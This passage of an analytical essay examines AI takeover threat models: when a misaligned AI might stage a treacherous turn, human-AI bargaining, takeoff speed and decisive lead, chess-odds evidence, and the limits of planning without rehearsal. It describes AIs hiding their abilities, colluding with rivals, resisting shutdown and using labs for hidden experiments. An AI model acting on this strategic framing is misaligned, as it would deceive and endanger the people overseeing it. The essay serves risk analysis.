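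Rival AIs also affect the timing. Carlsmith expects the first superintelligence to arrive in a world that already has many slightly weaker systems. Its developer may have used earlier generations to strengthen cybersecurity and test the monitoring, and some of them may be helping to oversee it. Other companies' systems will be improving quickly too. If these conditions keep the later chance of success at 40% instead of 60%, the break-even $h$ falls from 50% to 25%. The waiting AI could also lose its chance because a rival seizes power first. And if defences improve faster than the AI does, $p_1$ falls below $p_0$, and waiting lowers the AI's chance of success whatever the value of $h$.

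But Carlsmith warns that a world relying on dangerous AIs to check one another is vulnerable if those rivals team up, or if each of them separately stops working for humans. A coalition might have a much better chance of winning than any member alone, but it would also be harder to hide, because any member could betray the plot and any message between them could expose it.

Salib and Goldstein see a similar tension. They assume that whoever attacks first has an advantage, so neither side should wait too long. But as long as an AI can keep that advantage, waiting gives it time to plan a more effective attack. The strategic argument therefore predicts a late strike only from an AI that is secure in its position, patient, and gaining on its opponents.

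### Could humans and AIs make a deal instead?

So far the AI has chosen between attacking and accepting whatever humans offer, but people could also negotiate with it. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, starts from the fact that most conflicts don't end in war, because war destroys things that both sides want. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. War is then worth 40% of the total to each side, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%.

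The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states ever fight, given that a bargain of this kind exists. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* summarizes his two main answers. States have private information about their strength and resolve and may misrepresent it, and they can't always commit to keeping an agreement. Goldstein thinks both problems would be especially severe between humans and AIs. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and nobody has fought such a war before. AI power is also likely to keep growing, perhaps in jumps, so an AI that became stronger after an agreement would have reason to demand new terms.

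Goldstein adds that human enemies often limit a war by sparing things that both sides have, such as cities and civilians. An AI may have neither, which leaves fewer obvious limits for the two sides to settle on.

An AI that hides its abilities makes the information problem worse. An AI that would prefer a deal has to reveal that its goals differ from its owner's in order to bargain, which gives the owner a reason to replace it. If the AI is also growing more powerful, and its chance of winning will rise from 30% to 60%, it has a reason to wait, but humans who see this coming have a reason to shut it down now. Their urgency raises $h$, which gives the AI a reason to move sooner.

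Salib and Goldstein think that today's law puts the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They use these payoffs, with the humans' payoff first:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

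An "attack" by humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order assumes that attacking is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would give a different game. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Their remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Courts can then enforce small trades, such as computing power in exchange for a new vaccine. A treaty not to destroy each other would still be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. In their model each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful attack. Trade raises $v$ in the earlier inequality.

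That sum requires the trades to continue. If each trade had a chance $q$ of being the last, the expected total would be $3/q$, which exceeds 5,000 only when $q$ is below 0.06%. Larger trades would allow a higher $q$, but an AI that expects humans to cancel its rights soon has little reason to rely on long-run gains. Salib and Goldstein note that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even in the version where trade is most rewarding. If either side expects the other to attack, it should attack too.

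Trade may also only postpone the conflict. Salib and Goldstein take seriously the possibility that an AI uses its earnings to grow until it no longer needs or fears humans. If an AI values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and trade at 0.5, it would keep the peace while its chance of victory is 30% and attack at 60%, which would be a treacherous turn. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to forbid AIs from improving their own capabilities without human oversight, and to have humans invest in defences. One suggestion is a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if humans were about to lose, so that even a victorious AI would suffer a heavy loss.

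They also argue that humans could have something to sell for longer than people expect. Even an AI that was better at every task might leave some work to humans, because its own time would be more valuable elsewhere. This would no longer hold if the AI ran short of something humans need to stay alive, such as energy, because keeping people alive would then cost more than their work was worth.

Another difficulty is that humanity doesn't make decisions as a single player. Salib and Goldstein observe that a company that shuts down a misaligned AI keeps most of the benefit, while the risk of retaliation falls on everyone. A single firm could therefore break a peace that nearly everyone else wanted to keep. They think the AI's side might be more united if it consisted of many copies of one system with identical goals.

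One commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war*, the online introduction to Goldstein's paper, rejects the comparison with war. The commenter pictures AI doom as more like a hurricane or an asteroid, and says that negotiation is a small part of an ant's problem in surviving humans. Goldstein agrees that his model doesn't apply to such extreme differences in power and restricts it to AIs of roughly human-level strength. Salib and Goldstein say of legal rights for an overwhelmingly powerful AI, "We are dead either way." The bargaining view is therefore most useful for AIs that could lose a war, and bargaining offers little protection against one that could win with almost no losses.

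## How far ahead would one system have to be, and how quickly?

For a sudden strike to defeat humanity with almost no losses to the attacker, one AI system, or a group of systems acting together, would have to be far stronger than both people and any other AI that might take their side. Otherwise, those other AIs could notice the attacker's preparations, repair the software flaws it planned to exploit, or design a vaccine against a disease it released.

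In Katja Grace's summary of Bostrom's account in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a project gains a decisive strategic advantage if it is far enough ahead of the next one, and a faster takeoff widens the gap. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead. Grace adds that capability alone isn't enough. If thousands of companies each ran copies of one AI program for their own purposes, the program would have no strategic advantage, even if the copies together could outperform all of humanity.

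In a guest contribution to Grace's notes, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Even that would give it only a modest fraction of world output, and after a 1,000-fold rise it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely, because new technologies usually spread and a small group can normally gain more by selling its invention than by hoarding it. Bigger budgets make the required jump smaller, so a project that spends $100 billion needs only a 100-fold rise to reach the same output.

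One commenter objected that a project doesn't have to outproduce the whole economy if it can defeat the main armies or steal what it needs. Another pointed to the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Others replied that the Spaniards owed much of their success to disease and local allies. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author of *AI 2027*, answered that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a human war. This seems right, but it also means the conquests are poor evidence about how large a technological lead has to be.

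### Why a short climb makes a small lead matter

Suppose that two projects follow the same path from human-level AI to superintelligence. The climb takes $T$ months, and the rival starts $L$ months after the leader. When the leader reaches the top, the rival has completed this fraction of the climb:

$$\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{L}{T}\right)$$

If a rival is two months behind the leader and the climb in capability takes 24 months, the rival will be 92% of the way through when the leader finishes. If the climb takes only one month, the leader will finish before the rival starts.

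| Length of the climb | Progress of a rival two months behind | Progress of a rival four months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 92% | 83% |
| 12 months | 83% | 67% |
| 6 months | 67% | 33% |
| 1 month | Not started | Not started |

These figures measure progress in time rather than capability. If capability grows 1,000-fold during the climb at a steady percentage rate, a rival that is 92% of the way up has only about 56% of the leader's capability. In a six-month climb, a rival two months behind has 10%. Whether 56% is enough to stop the leader depends on the contest. It might be more than enough to detect a plot but too little to win a war between machines.

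### Bostrom's relation between effort and difficulty

To estimate how long the climb would take, Bostrom used a relation that *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier instalment of Grace's notes, states as follows:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects effort to rise once AI reaches human level, because success attracts money and researchers. He expects it to rise further after what he calls the crossover, when the system's own work drives most of its improvement. He also thinks recalcitrance could be low, since a project can buy more hardware and a capable AI can quickly read what people have written.

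Bostrom concludes that a fast takeoff (minutes to days) or a moderate one (months or years) is more likely than a slow one (decades or centuries). Many later writers call any takeoff that takes years slow, so those who predict a "slow" takeoff may agree with Bostrom about the timing.

The relation is true by definition, so it can't tell us how quickly AI will improve until we know how its two terms behave. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats self-improvement as a differential equation and starts with the case in which capability grows in proportion to its current level. A slightly more general version shows what is at stake for the gap. Let $I$ be the system's intelligence, $k$ a constant, and $p$ a number that describes how strongly intelligence feeds back into its own growth:

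$$\frac{dI}{dt} = kI^{\,p}$$

If $p$ is 1, intelligence doubles at regular intervals, and a rival that stays a fixed time behind the leader always has the same fraction of the leader's intelligence. If $p$ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so that fraction gradually grows.

If $p$ is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. When the first takes 12 months, the next takes six, then three, and the equation gives infinite intelligence after 24 months. Physical limits would prevent that, but a lead can become very large before they apply. A leader that is two months ahead is only 8% stronger than its rival at the start. After 22 months it is twice as strong, and a week before the 24-month mark it is almost ten times as strong, although the rival is still two months behind.

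Grace doubts that Bostrom has shown the feedback to be this strong. In one of her examples, Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the change saves them 0.05% of their time, so Google makes its next improvement only 0.05% faster. A project has to supply most of its own inputs before this feedback matters much. She also looked at renewable energy, where government research funding rose steeply around 1980, and found surprisingly little relation between the funding and several measures of technical progress.

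She also questions the supposed easy gains, because an AI would probably have read most of the internet before reaching human level. That objection has held up, since developers now train language models on vast amounts of online text long before the models can do a researcher's job.

### A test for slow takeoff

Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed that uses economic growth, so nobody has to measure intelligence. As quoted by AI Impacts, a takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In a slow takeoff, output would also double over eight years before it doubled over two. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year. World output now takes around 25 years to double, so people would almost certainly notice the faster growth.

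But the test measures the economy, and AI capability could grow steadily for years and still fail it. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes this point by separating the part of the economy driven by AI from the rest. Suppose the AI part begins at 0.1% of world output and doubles every six months, and the rest stays constant. After four and a half years, total output has risen by only about 50%. It then doubles within the next year. The AI part has grown at the same rate throughout, but no four-year doubling of total output comes before the one-year doubling.

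A gradual takeoff can also be short. Tom Davidson modelled how computing power, software progress and automation would interact during takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports his prediction that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He predicted that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

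In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gives about a 10% chance that AI goes from being able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in less than three months, 25% that this takes less than a year, and 50% that it takes less than three years. These figures assume that AGI arrives by 2100, and he calls the three-month figure especially uncertain. When the leader finished, a rival two months behind would be 94% of the way through a three-year takeoff, but at most a third of the way through one shorter than three months. So even someone who expects a gradual takeoff could reasonably give some weight to the possibility of a decisive lead.

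### Yudkowsky against Hanson and Christiano

The argument over takeoff became prominent in 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts. They later collected the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is slang for a sudden leap to superintelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades or longer. Yudkowsky thought AI could go from roughly human-like to unimaginably superintelligent in anywhere from a few hours to a few years.

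Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be simulations of scanned human brains, which now looks unlikely. But his doubt that one project would outgrow the rest of the world doesn't depend on that assumption, and he repeated the doubt in a review of Bostrom's book. An AI project begins as a small part of an economy that supplies its chips, tools and ideas, and the rest of that economy is improving too.

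By 2021, Christiano was the main defender of gradual progress. He argues that before anybody builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that will have almost as much effect on the world. In their debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky accepts that there will always be some kind of precursor, but denies that one with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. He gives the example of the Wright brothers, who he says didn't build earlier aircraft that flew 80% slower.

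His main example is the chimpanzee, which shares most of our brain design but has had nowhere near a tenth of our effect on the planet. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so small changes could bring large gains in abilities it had neglected. AI companies, by contrast, are looking for useful abilities, so they should pick up such gains as they go. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales soar once it adds one, but a firm that cared about profit would have done so years earlier.

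Yudkowsky answers that human evolution is still evidence about what is possible. A fairly small number of genetic changes produced minds that could master nuclear physics and spaceflight, so there must be small changes in design that yield very broad abilities. This shows that a jump is possible, but not that AI developers will find one suddenly, or that only one of them will. Christiano gives reasons to put limited weight on the example, and Astral Codex Ten also concludes that we shouldn't rely on it much.

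Self-improvement raises the same disagreement. Yudkowsky asks why minds that think a million times faster than ours should still need a year and a half to design each generation of computer hardware. Christiano says AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. The mediocre AI would already have sped up research everywhere, so the great AI would arrive in a world that was changing quickly.

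Part of Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on a jump in ability. An AI planning a treacherous turn would wait while it could hide only 95% of its activity and strike once it could hide everything, so its behaviour could change abruptly even if its skill at concealment improved smoothly. Regulation might also keep useful AI out of the economy, and Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on trend until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

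This is a good objection to using world output as an alarm, but it doesn't show that one AI system would be far ahead of the others. If the leading system can conceal everything in March and a rival two months behind can do so in May, the leader still has to defeat a rival that is nearly as capable. For Yudkowsky's argument to work, the final gains in capability must be fast as well as hidden.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree less than their debate suggests. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, which is high given that a fast takeoff could kill everyone.

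### Other strong AIs

In a June 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano argued that by the time any AI could decisively defeat humanity with nanotechnology, other strong AI systems would already exist. Those systems would either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research. In the second case, the defenders would have better laboratories, sensors and medicine than today's, and capable machines working for them.

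I.J. Good's old image of one machine outthinking everyone else therefore leaves out much of what Christiano expects the world to contain. But Christiano's reply is only partly reassuring, because people die in one of its two cases. It is a much stronger objection to a single system winning from far ahead than to takeover by AI systems in general.

Some reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also dispute the jump in capability that puts Sable ahead of everything else. If several companies had AI of similar ability, Sable would have to succeed in sabotaging all of them, and some of the systems protecting them would be nearly as capable as Sable.

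If the rival systems teamed up against people, as Carlsmith warns they might, the relevant gap would be between AI systems and people, and a close race between AI companies would not narrow it.

### Can a slow takeoff still produce a decisive lead?

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, started from Christiano's own forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At several points in the past 300 years, he argued, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If progress goes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to three years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.

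Kokotajlo thought a company could plausibly build up such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret, even if the rest of the world was making discoveries faster. The company could use everyone's public discoveries plus its own secret ones, while each rival would have only the public ones and its own secrets. Spying and leaks might not speed up along with research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that a takeoff of this kind would give one project or AI the ability to take over the world.

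Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" is decisive strategic advantage), he says he confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has three years' worth of ideas that nobody else knows, and then everyone starts to innovate ten times faster. Rivals can now find those ideas in about 0.3 years. On Kokotajlo's scale, a decisive advantage in a world moving ten times faster requires a three-year lead, so the company has only a tenth of the lead it needs.

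He compares two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays the same. If most of the acceleration comes from public research, which acts like a wind blowing on both cars, the lead in seconds shrinks.

Kokotajlo writes, "My original argument was wrong", though he still thinks that faster progress makes a shorter lead sufficient. He also suggests that a single corporation would probably have enough of an advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. It might not have to fight a government, because it could gain control of one through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks. That makes a decisive lead more plausible in a slow takeoff, but the campaign he has in mind would be political and take many steps.

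### Byrnes's argument for a sudden jump

The evidence for gradual progress comes largely from today's AI, and Steven Byrnes thinks the dangerous kind will be different. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects a far more powerful and efficient kind of AI to emerge suddenly into "an utterly unprepared world". He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has yet discovered, and offers the human brain as proof that it exists. He believes large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, lack this core and won't scale to superintelligence.

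Byrnes guesses that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of further research. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years that *AI 2027* allows for. If 300 researchers could divide 30 person-years evenly among themselves, they would finish in about five weeks, before a competitor two months behind had begun the same work.

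Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for long, but he names a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also argues that one general design can replace much specialised development. Billions of people, for example, share basically one brain design, and a person who wants to do industrial design can simply learn it.

In the comments on *Foom and Doom 1*, a critic named Ryan replies that a weaker version of the new approach would come first. Developers could combine it with language models, or run an inefficient version on a huge cluster of chips. He expects such a cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a single gaming computer. He adds that language models also have a fairly simple core but still took many years to develop.

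Byrnes answers that a weak version might not look impressive, because language models can already do whatever it can do. The new approach would attract notice only when nearly finished. Another commenter argues that evolution must have built the brain from many separately useful innovations, so it probably isn't all or nothing. A third person compares this to copying a steam engine. Engineers developed the engine through many cruder machines that worked, but a copy may do nothing until somebody adds the last part.

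The board game Go offers some evidence for each side. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught program, went from around the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat better than the best. Ryan warns that such progress can look misleadingly fast. He estimates that getting from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power, and notes that Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range.

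Byrnes could still be right despite these objections. The weak point in his argument is the figure of 0 to 30 person-years, which depends on a design nobody has seen. If the true figure were 30,000 person-years, a company with 1,000 researchers and no help from AI would need 30 years, and competitors would have plenty of time to copy its work.

### The race up to late 2026

Competition between AI developers has been close. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the capability lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Open models, which anyone can download and run, lagged the best models by about four months. An open model four months behind would be 83% of the way through a 24-month advance in capability when the leader finished it, but only a third of the way through a six-month advance.

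A company that holds first place for seven weeks isn't necessarily seven weeks ahead, because it may lose the lead when a competitor happens to release a model that month and regain it soon afterwards. Even so, 17 changes of leader in 28 months are hard to reconcile with one developer steadily pulling away.

A feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development could change this, and there are signs that part of one exists. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these percentages. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

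These findings are compatible. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Eliminating half the time that research takes would double its pace, and eliminating 90% would make it ten times as fast. The share of work that Claude leads may not match the share of time it saves, but the calculation shows why the pace could change little at first and then rise quickly as the remaining human work shrinks.

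Sudden gains do happen on individual tests. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well AI systems handle unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best frontier score was 0.5% at the test's release in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September on the foundation's standard set-up. Yudkowsky is right that progress can look abrupt on a measure people care about. But two competing companies made these gains within six weeks of each other, so neither was alone at the top.

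Public data mostly cover models that companies have released or submitted for testing. They can't show how far ahead an unreleased model is, or how much a company is using it to build the next one. Kokotajlo expected leading companies in a takeoff to stop publishing and keep their best systems for their own research. A company that did this might appear to be falling behind while its real lead grew. A system that hid its abilities from its developer would distort even the company's private measurements. If Byrnes is right, the project that matters may not appear in the rankings until it is almost finished.

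## Can intelligence alone plan a winning move without rehearsal?

An AI system that led every rival would still have to defeat humanity with a plan it had never tried. The usual reason for thinking it could is the chess argument that Yudkowsky and Soares use to defend the ending of Sable's story. An early version appears in *Belief in Intelligence*, where Yudkowsky says he can predict that Garry Kasparov will win. He still can't predict Kasparov's moves any better than a lesser grandmaster's, because in both cases he would have to name the move that looks best to him.

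A reader objects in *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence* that the same goes for a fair coin. Nobody can predict a single toss, but anyone can predict that about half of a long series will be heads. So foreseeing a result without the steps doesn't require an intelligent player, only a known regularity. In chess, the regularity is the Elo rating system, which converts a rating gap $D$ into the stronger player's expected score, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half:

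$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the physicist and blogger titotal used chess ratings to estimate that an amateur rated about 1100 would have a one in 1.3 million chance of beating Stockfish 14, rated about 3549. Chess ratings are calculated from past games, but there is no similar record of AI attacks on humanity from which to estimate the odds.

Chess also suits a planner unusually well. Both players see the whole board and the rules never change, so a program can calculate exactly which position will follow each move. It can also play against itself millions of times before it meets an opponent. An AI planning an attack would have to guess at much that it couldn't see, such as which laboratories keep backup records or how an army would react to a blackout. Some of those guesses would be wrong, and it couldn't tell which.

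### Chess at a handicap

A stronger chess player can give "odds" by starting without some pieces, which provides a rough measure of how many pieces an advantage in skill is worth. In 2023, titotal tried this against Stockfish and won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and about 30 more to get a win.

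Playing at queen odds, where the opponent starts without a queen, titotal swapped pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, titotal began with 39 points of material against 30. Swapping off all the bishops and knights left 27 against 18, which turned a 30% advantage into a 50% one. titotal concluded that a large enough imbalance of resources will defeat any amount of intelligence.

That seems right, but the size of the imbalance in this experiment was misleading. Stockfish evaluates its moves against the opponent's best reply, so it doesn't set the traps that catch people. The developers of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, later trained versions specifically for odds games. In March 2024, before that training, Leela started without a knight and lost clearly to the grandmaster David Navara. In December, a specially trained version gave the same odds to Awonder Liang, whose rating was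 almost identical to Navara's, and won. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the improvement to the new network.

Leela then took on larger handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without only a knight. Several grandmasters tried for the $300 prize, but only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest players at fast chess, finished with a winning score.

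| Opponent | Leela starts without | Opponent's time for the game | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | A knight | Fast games | 3–7 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | A knight | Fast games | 9.5–4.5 |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | A knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 3.5–4.5 |
| Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | A knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 8.5–0.5 |
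| Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| 17 club players and masters, November 2025 | A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
| Jeffery Xiong, by March 2026 | A queen, against a missing knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |

Time to think makes a large difference to people playing Leela. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the bots, reports that Benjamin narrowly won with an hour for each game. In the same week, Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost heavily at three minutes. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that people facing Leela at rook odds play about 600 rating points better in the long games than in the short ones. By the Elo formula, falling 600 points behind an equal opponent lowers a player's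 expected score from 50% to 3%. Leela usually moves within a second or two in both kinds of game.

If the real world works at all like this, an attack that leaves people no time to think favours the cleverer side, and a plot they discover early favours the side with more resources. But even slow games at rook odds were hard for people to win. In the Jerusalem event, everyone who beat Leela scored at least 97% for accuracy, as measured by another engine.

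The chess engine Leela avoids even trades when it starts with fewer pieces because, as Kaufman (2025) explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. An amateur in the same discussion, given a rook's head start, partly countered this by locking the pawns together and shuffling his king back and forth. He drew five of his 14 games and lost the rest. Humanity also only has to avoid losing, and a defender with that aim can sometimes remove the complications that a cleverer attacker needs.

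The ratings estimates are Kaufman's own, but anyone can look up the games online. The games are good evidence that skill can offset far more material than most players thought possible, but much weaker evidence that it can do so without rehearsal. Leela's big improvement came from training for the handicap, and Kaufman chose its openings partly by how well they had worked against people. By December 2025, the odds bots had played more than a million games, whereas an AI would have no such practice at defeating humanity.

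titotal notes that the real world also contains secrets, new technology and betrayal, which all favour the more intelligent side. On the other hand, humanity's advantage might be much larger than a queen, since a rogue AI that people caught early would face every army while depending on them for electricity.

### Learning from little evidence

Yudkowsky thinks that a sufficiently intelligent system would need far less practice than people do. The first item in *AGI Ruin* describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, without studying any human games. He infers that AGI will not be limited to human ability or human learning speed.

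He adds that the theoretical limits on learning are very high. One bit of evidence, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can on average rule out at most about half of the possibilities a learner is considering. Picking out one hypothesis from a billion equally likely ones therefore takes at least about 30 bits, because $2^{30}$ is slightly more than a billion. A single photograph can contain millions of bits.

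Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) imagines people using evidence this well. Humanity receives a signal from space at one bit per second. Within five hours, people notice that it roughly repeats itself after 16,384 bits, and they work out its layout by comparing how many bits change between one group and the next. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* summarizes the moral that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently in absolute terms. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

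Considering a hypothesis is much easier than knowing that it is true, and an engineer whose device has to work the first time needs to know. Three frames of a falling apple also fit Newton's simpler theory. Defenders of the claim reply that the frames contain far more than the apple's position. The colours depend on quantum physics, for example, and the existence of a camera is a clue to how matter behaves. This is a reasonable point about fundamental laws, which leave traces everywhere, but it helps less with particular facts. A million photographs of apples may contain almost no information about how strongly an untested protein sticks to a human cell.

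AlphaZero is also a poor example of winning without rehearsal. Because it had the exact rules of Go, it could play as many perfectly accurate practice games as it needed before competing at that same game. A scientist can't discover the properties of a new material through self-play.

Yudkowsky accepts much of this. In item 11 of *AGI Ruin*, he says that a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be too expensive, so an AI able to build it must have abilities that carry over to problems far from anything it trained on. He adds that nobody could make a thousand failed attempts to destroy the world's AI chips, because people would notice. Both sides therefore agree that an attacker couldn't practise the whole attack, but they disagree about how far general ability can replace practice. Results from a program trained on one board game can't settle that disagreement.

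### Limits to the returns from intelligence

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that general ability can replace practice in long-term planning. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), they argue that the world is so unpredictable that extra planning skill helps less the further ahead a plan reaches. They expect people who use AI tools for short-term tasks to compete successfully with an AI that pursues long-term goals by itself.

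Weather forecasting shows how severe this could be. Suppose a small error in a forecast doubles every $\tau$ days. If the initial error is $e_0$ and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches $e_{\max}$, the forecast stays useful for

$$T = \tau \log_2\!\left(\frac{e_{\max}}{e_0}\right)$$

If errors double every two days, a forecaster whose measurements are a thousand times more precise can predict the weather only about 20 days further ahead. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* argues from this that someone much cleverer than a meteorologist would still have little advantage in a single bet on the weather a year from now, and that a struggle for world domination may also be a single bet.

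But the same commenter suggests that controlling the planet's weather might take fewer resources than predicting it. An attacker doesn't have to foresee everything if it can watch what happens and respond. This is a good answer to Barak and Edelman, since AI's clearest advantage is in reacting quickly. But a system that wins this way is running a campaign in the real world rather than making a single move, and somebody might see its mistakes.

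Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that other things limit progress even when intelligence is plentiful. Experiments on cells and animals take time because cells and animals grow at their own speed. Some data don't exist yet, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and human habits also slow things down. Amodei still thinks AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and he expects intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles eventually.

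Amodei's forecast implies that biology would advance about ten times as fast as it does now. At that rate, the week in Yudkowsky's 2008 story would bring only ten weeks of ordinary progress. The story works only if thought can replace nearly all of the laboratory work, and Amodei's estimate suggests that it can't at first.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think chess is unusual, and that there are few real-world tasks where human limitations matter enough for AI to far outperform us. For instance, they expect AI to be little better at forecasting political events than teams of trained people using simple software. This is a prediction about future systems and could be wrong.

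Building things adds further delays. Critics of takeover stories point out that the F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and that new drugs need years of trials. These examples probably overstate the delay, because fighter programmes also wait for budgets and committees, and an attacker wouldn't care whether its weapon was safe. But it would want to know that the weapon worked. It would have to make parts, test them and find out why they fail, and thinking faster wouldn't shorten the tests.

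Defenders of the fast stories reply that a planner can choose designs whose behaviour it can predict. For example, nobody can calculate the turbulence inside a water pipe, but engineers can still rely on the flow from the tap. The critics answer that engineers found such designs through many experiments. Whether a planner could design self-copying molecular machines without such experiments depends on the chemistry.

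An AI might also run the experiments it needs without attacking anyone. If companies use it to manage their laboratories, it could collect data with their approval and propose experiments that served a hidden purpose. This would solve part of the rehearsal problem, but the AI could learn only as fast as the laboratory worked and conduct only tests that looked legitimate.

### Twenty steps and ten plans

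A long plan, like a long story, is less likely to come true with each step it adds. With 20 independent steps and a 90% chance of success at each, the whole plan succeeds with probability

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

With ten independent plans of this quality, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-\left(1-0.9^{20}\right)^{10} \approx 0.73$$

The first figure supports the sceptics and the second supports Yudkowsky. Neither is a realistic estimate, because the steps aren't independent of one another, and neither are the plans.

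The 12% figure treats the AI as if it wrote down its plan and then followed it blindly. A capable planner would notice that a step had failed and try again. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt at a step works. Let $a$ be the chance that people notice a failed attempt and put an end to the campaign. If they don't, the AI repeats the step until it works or somebody notices. Its chance of completing $n$ steps is then

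$$\left(\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,a}\right)^{n}$$

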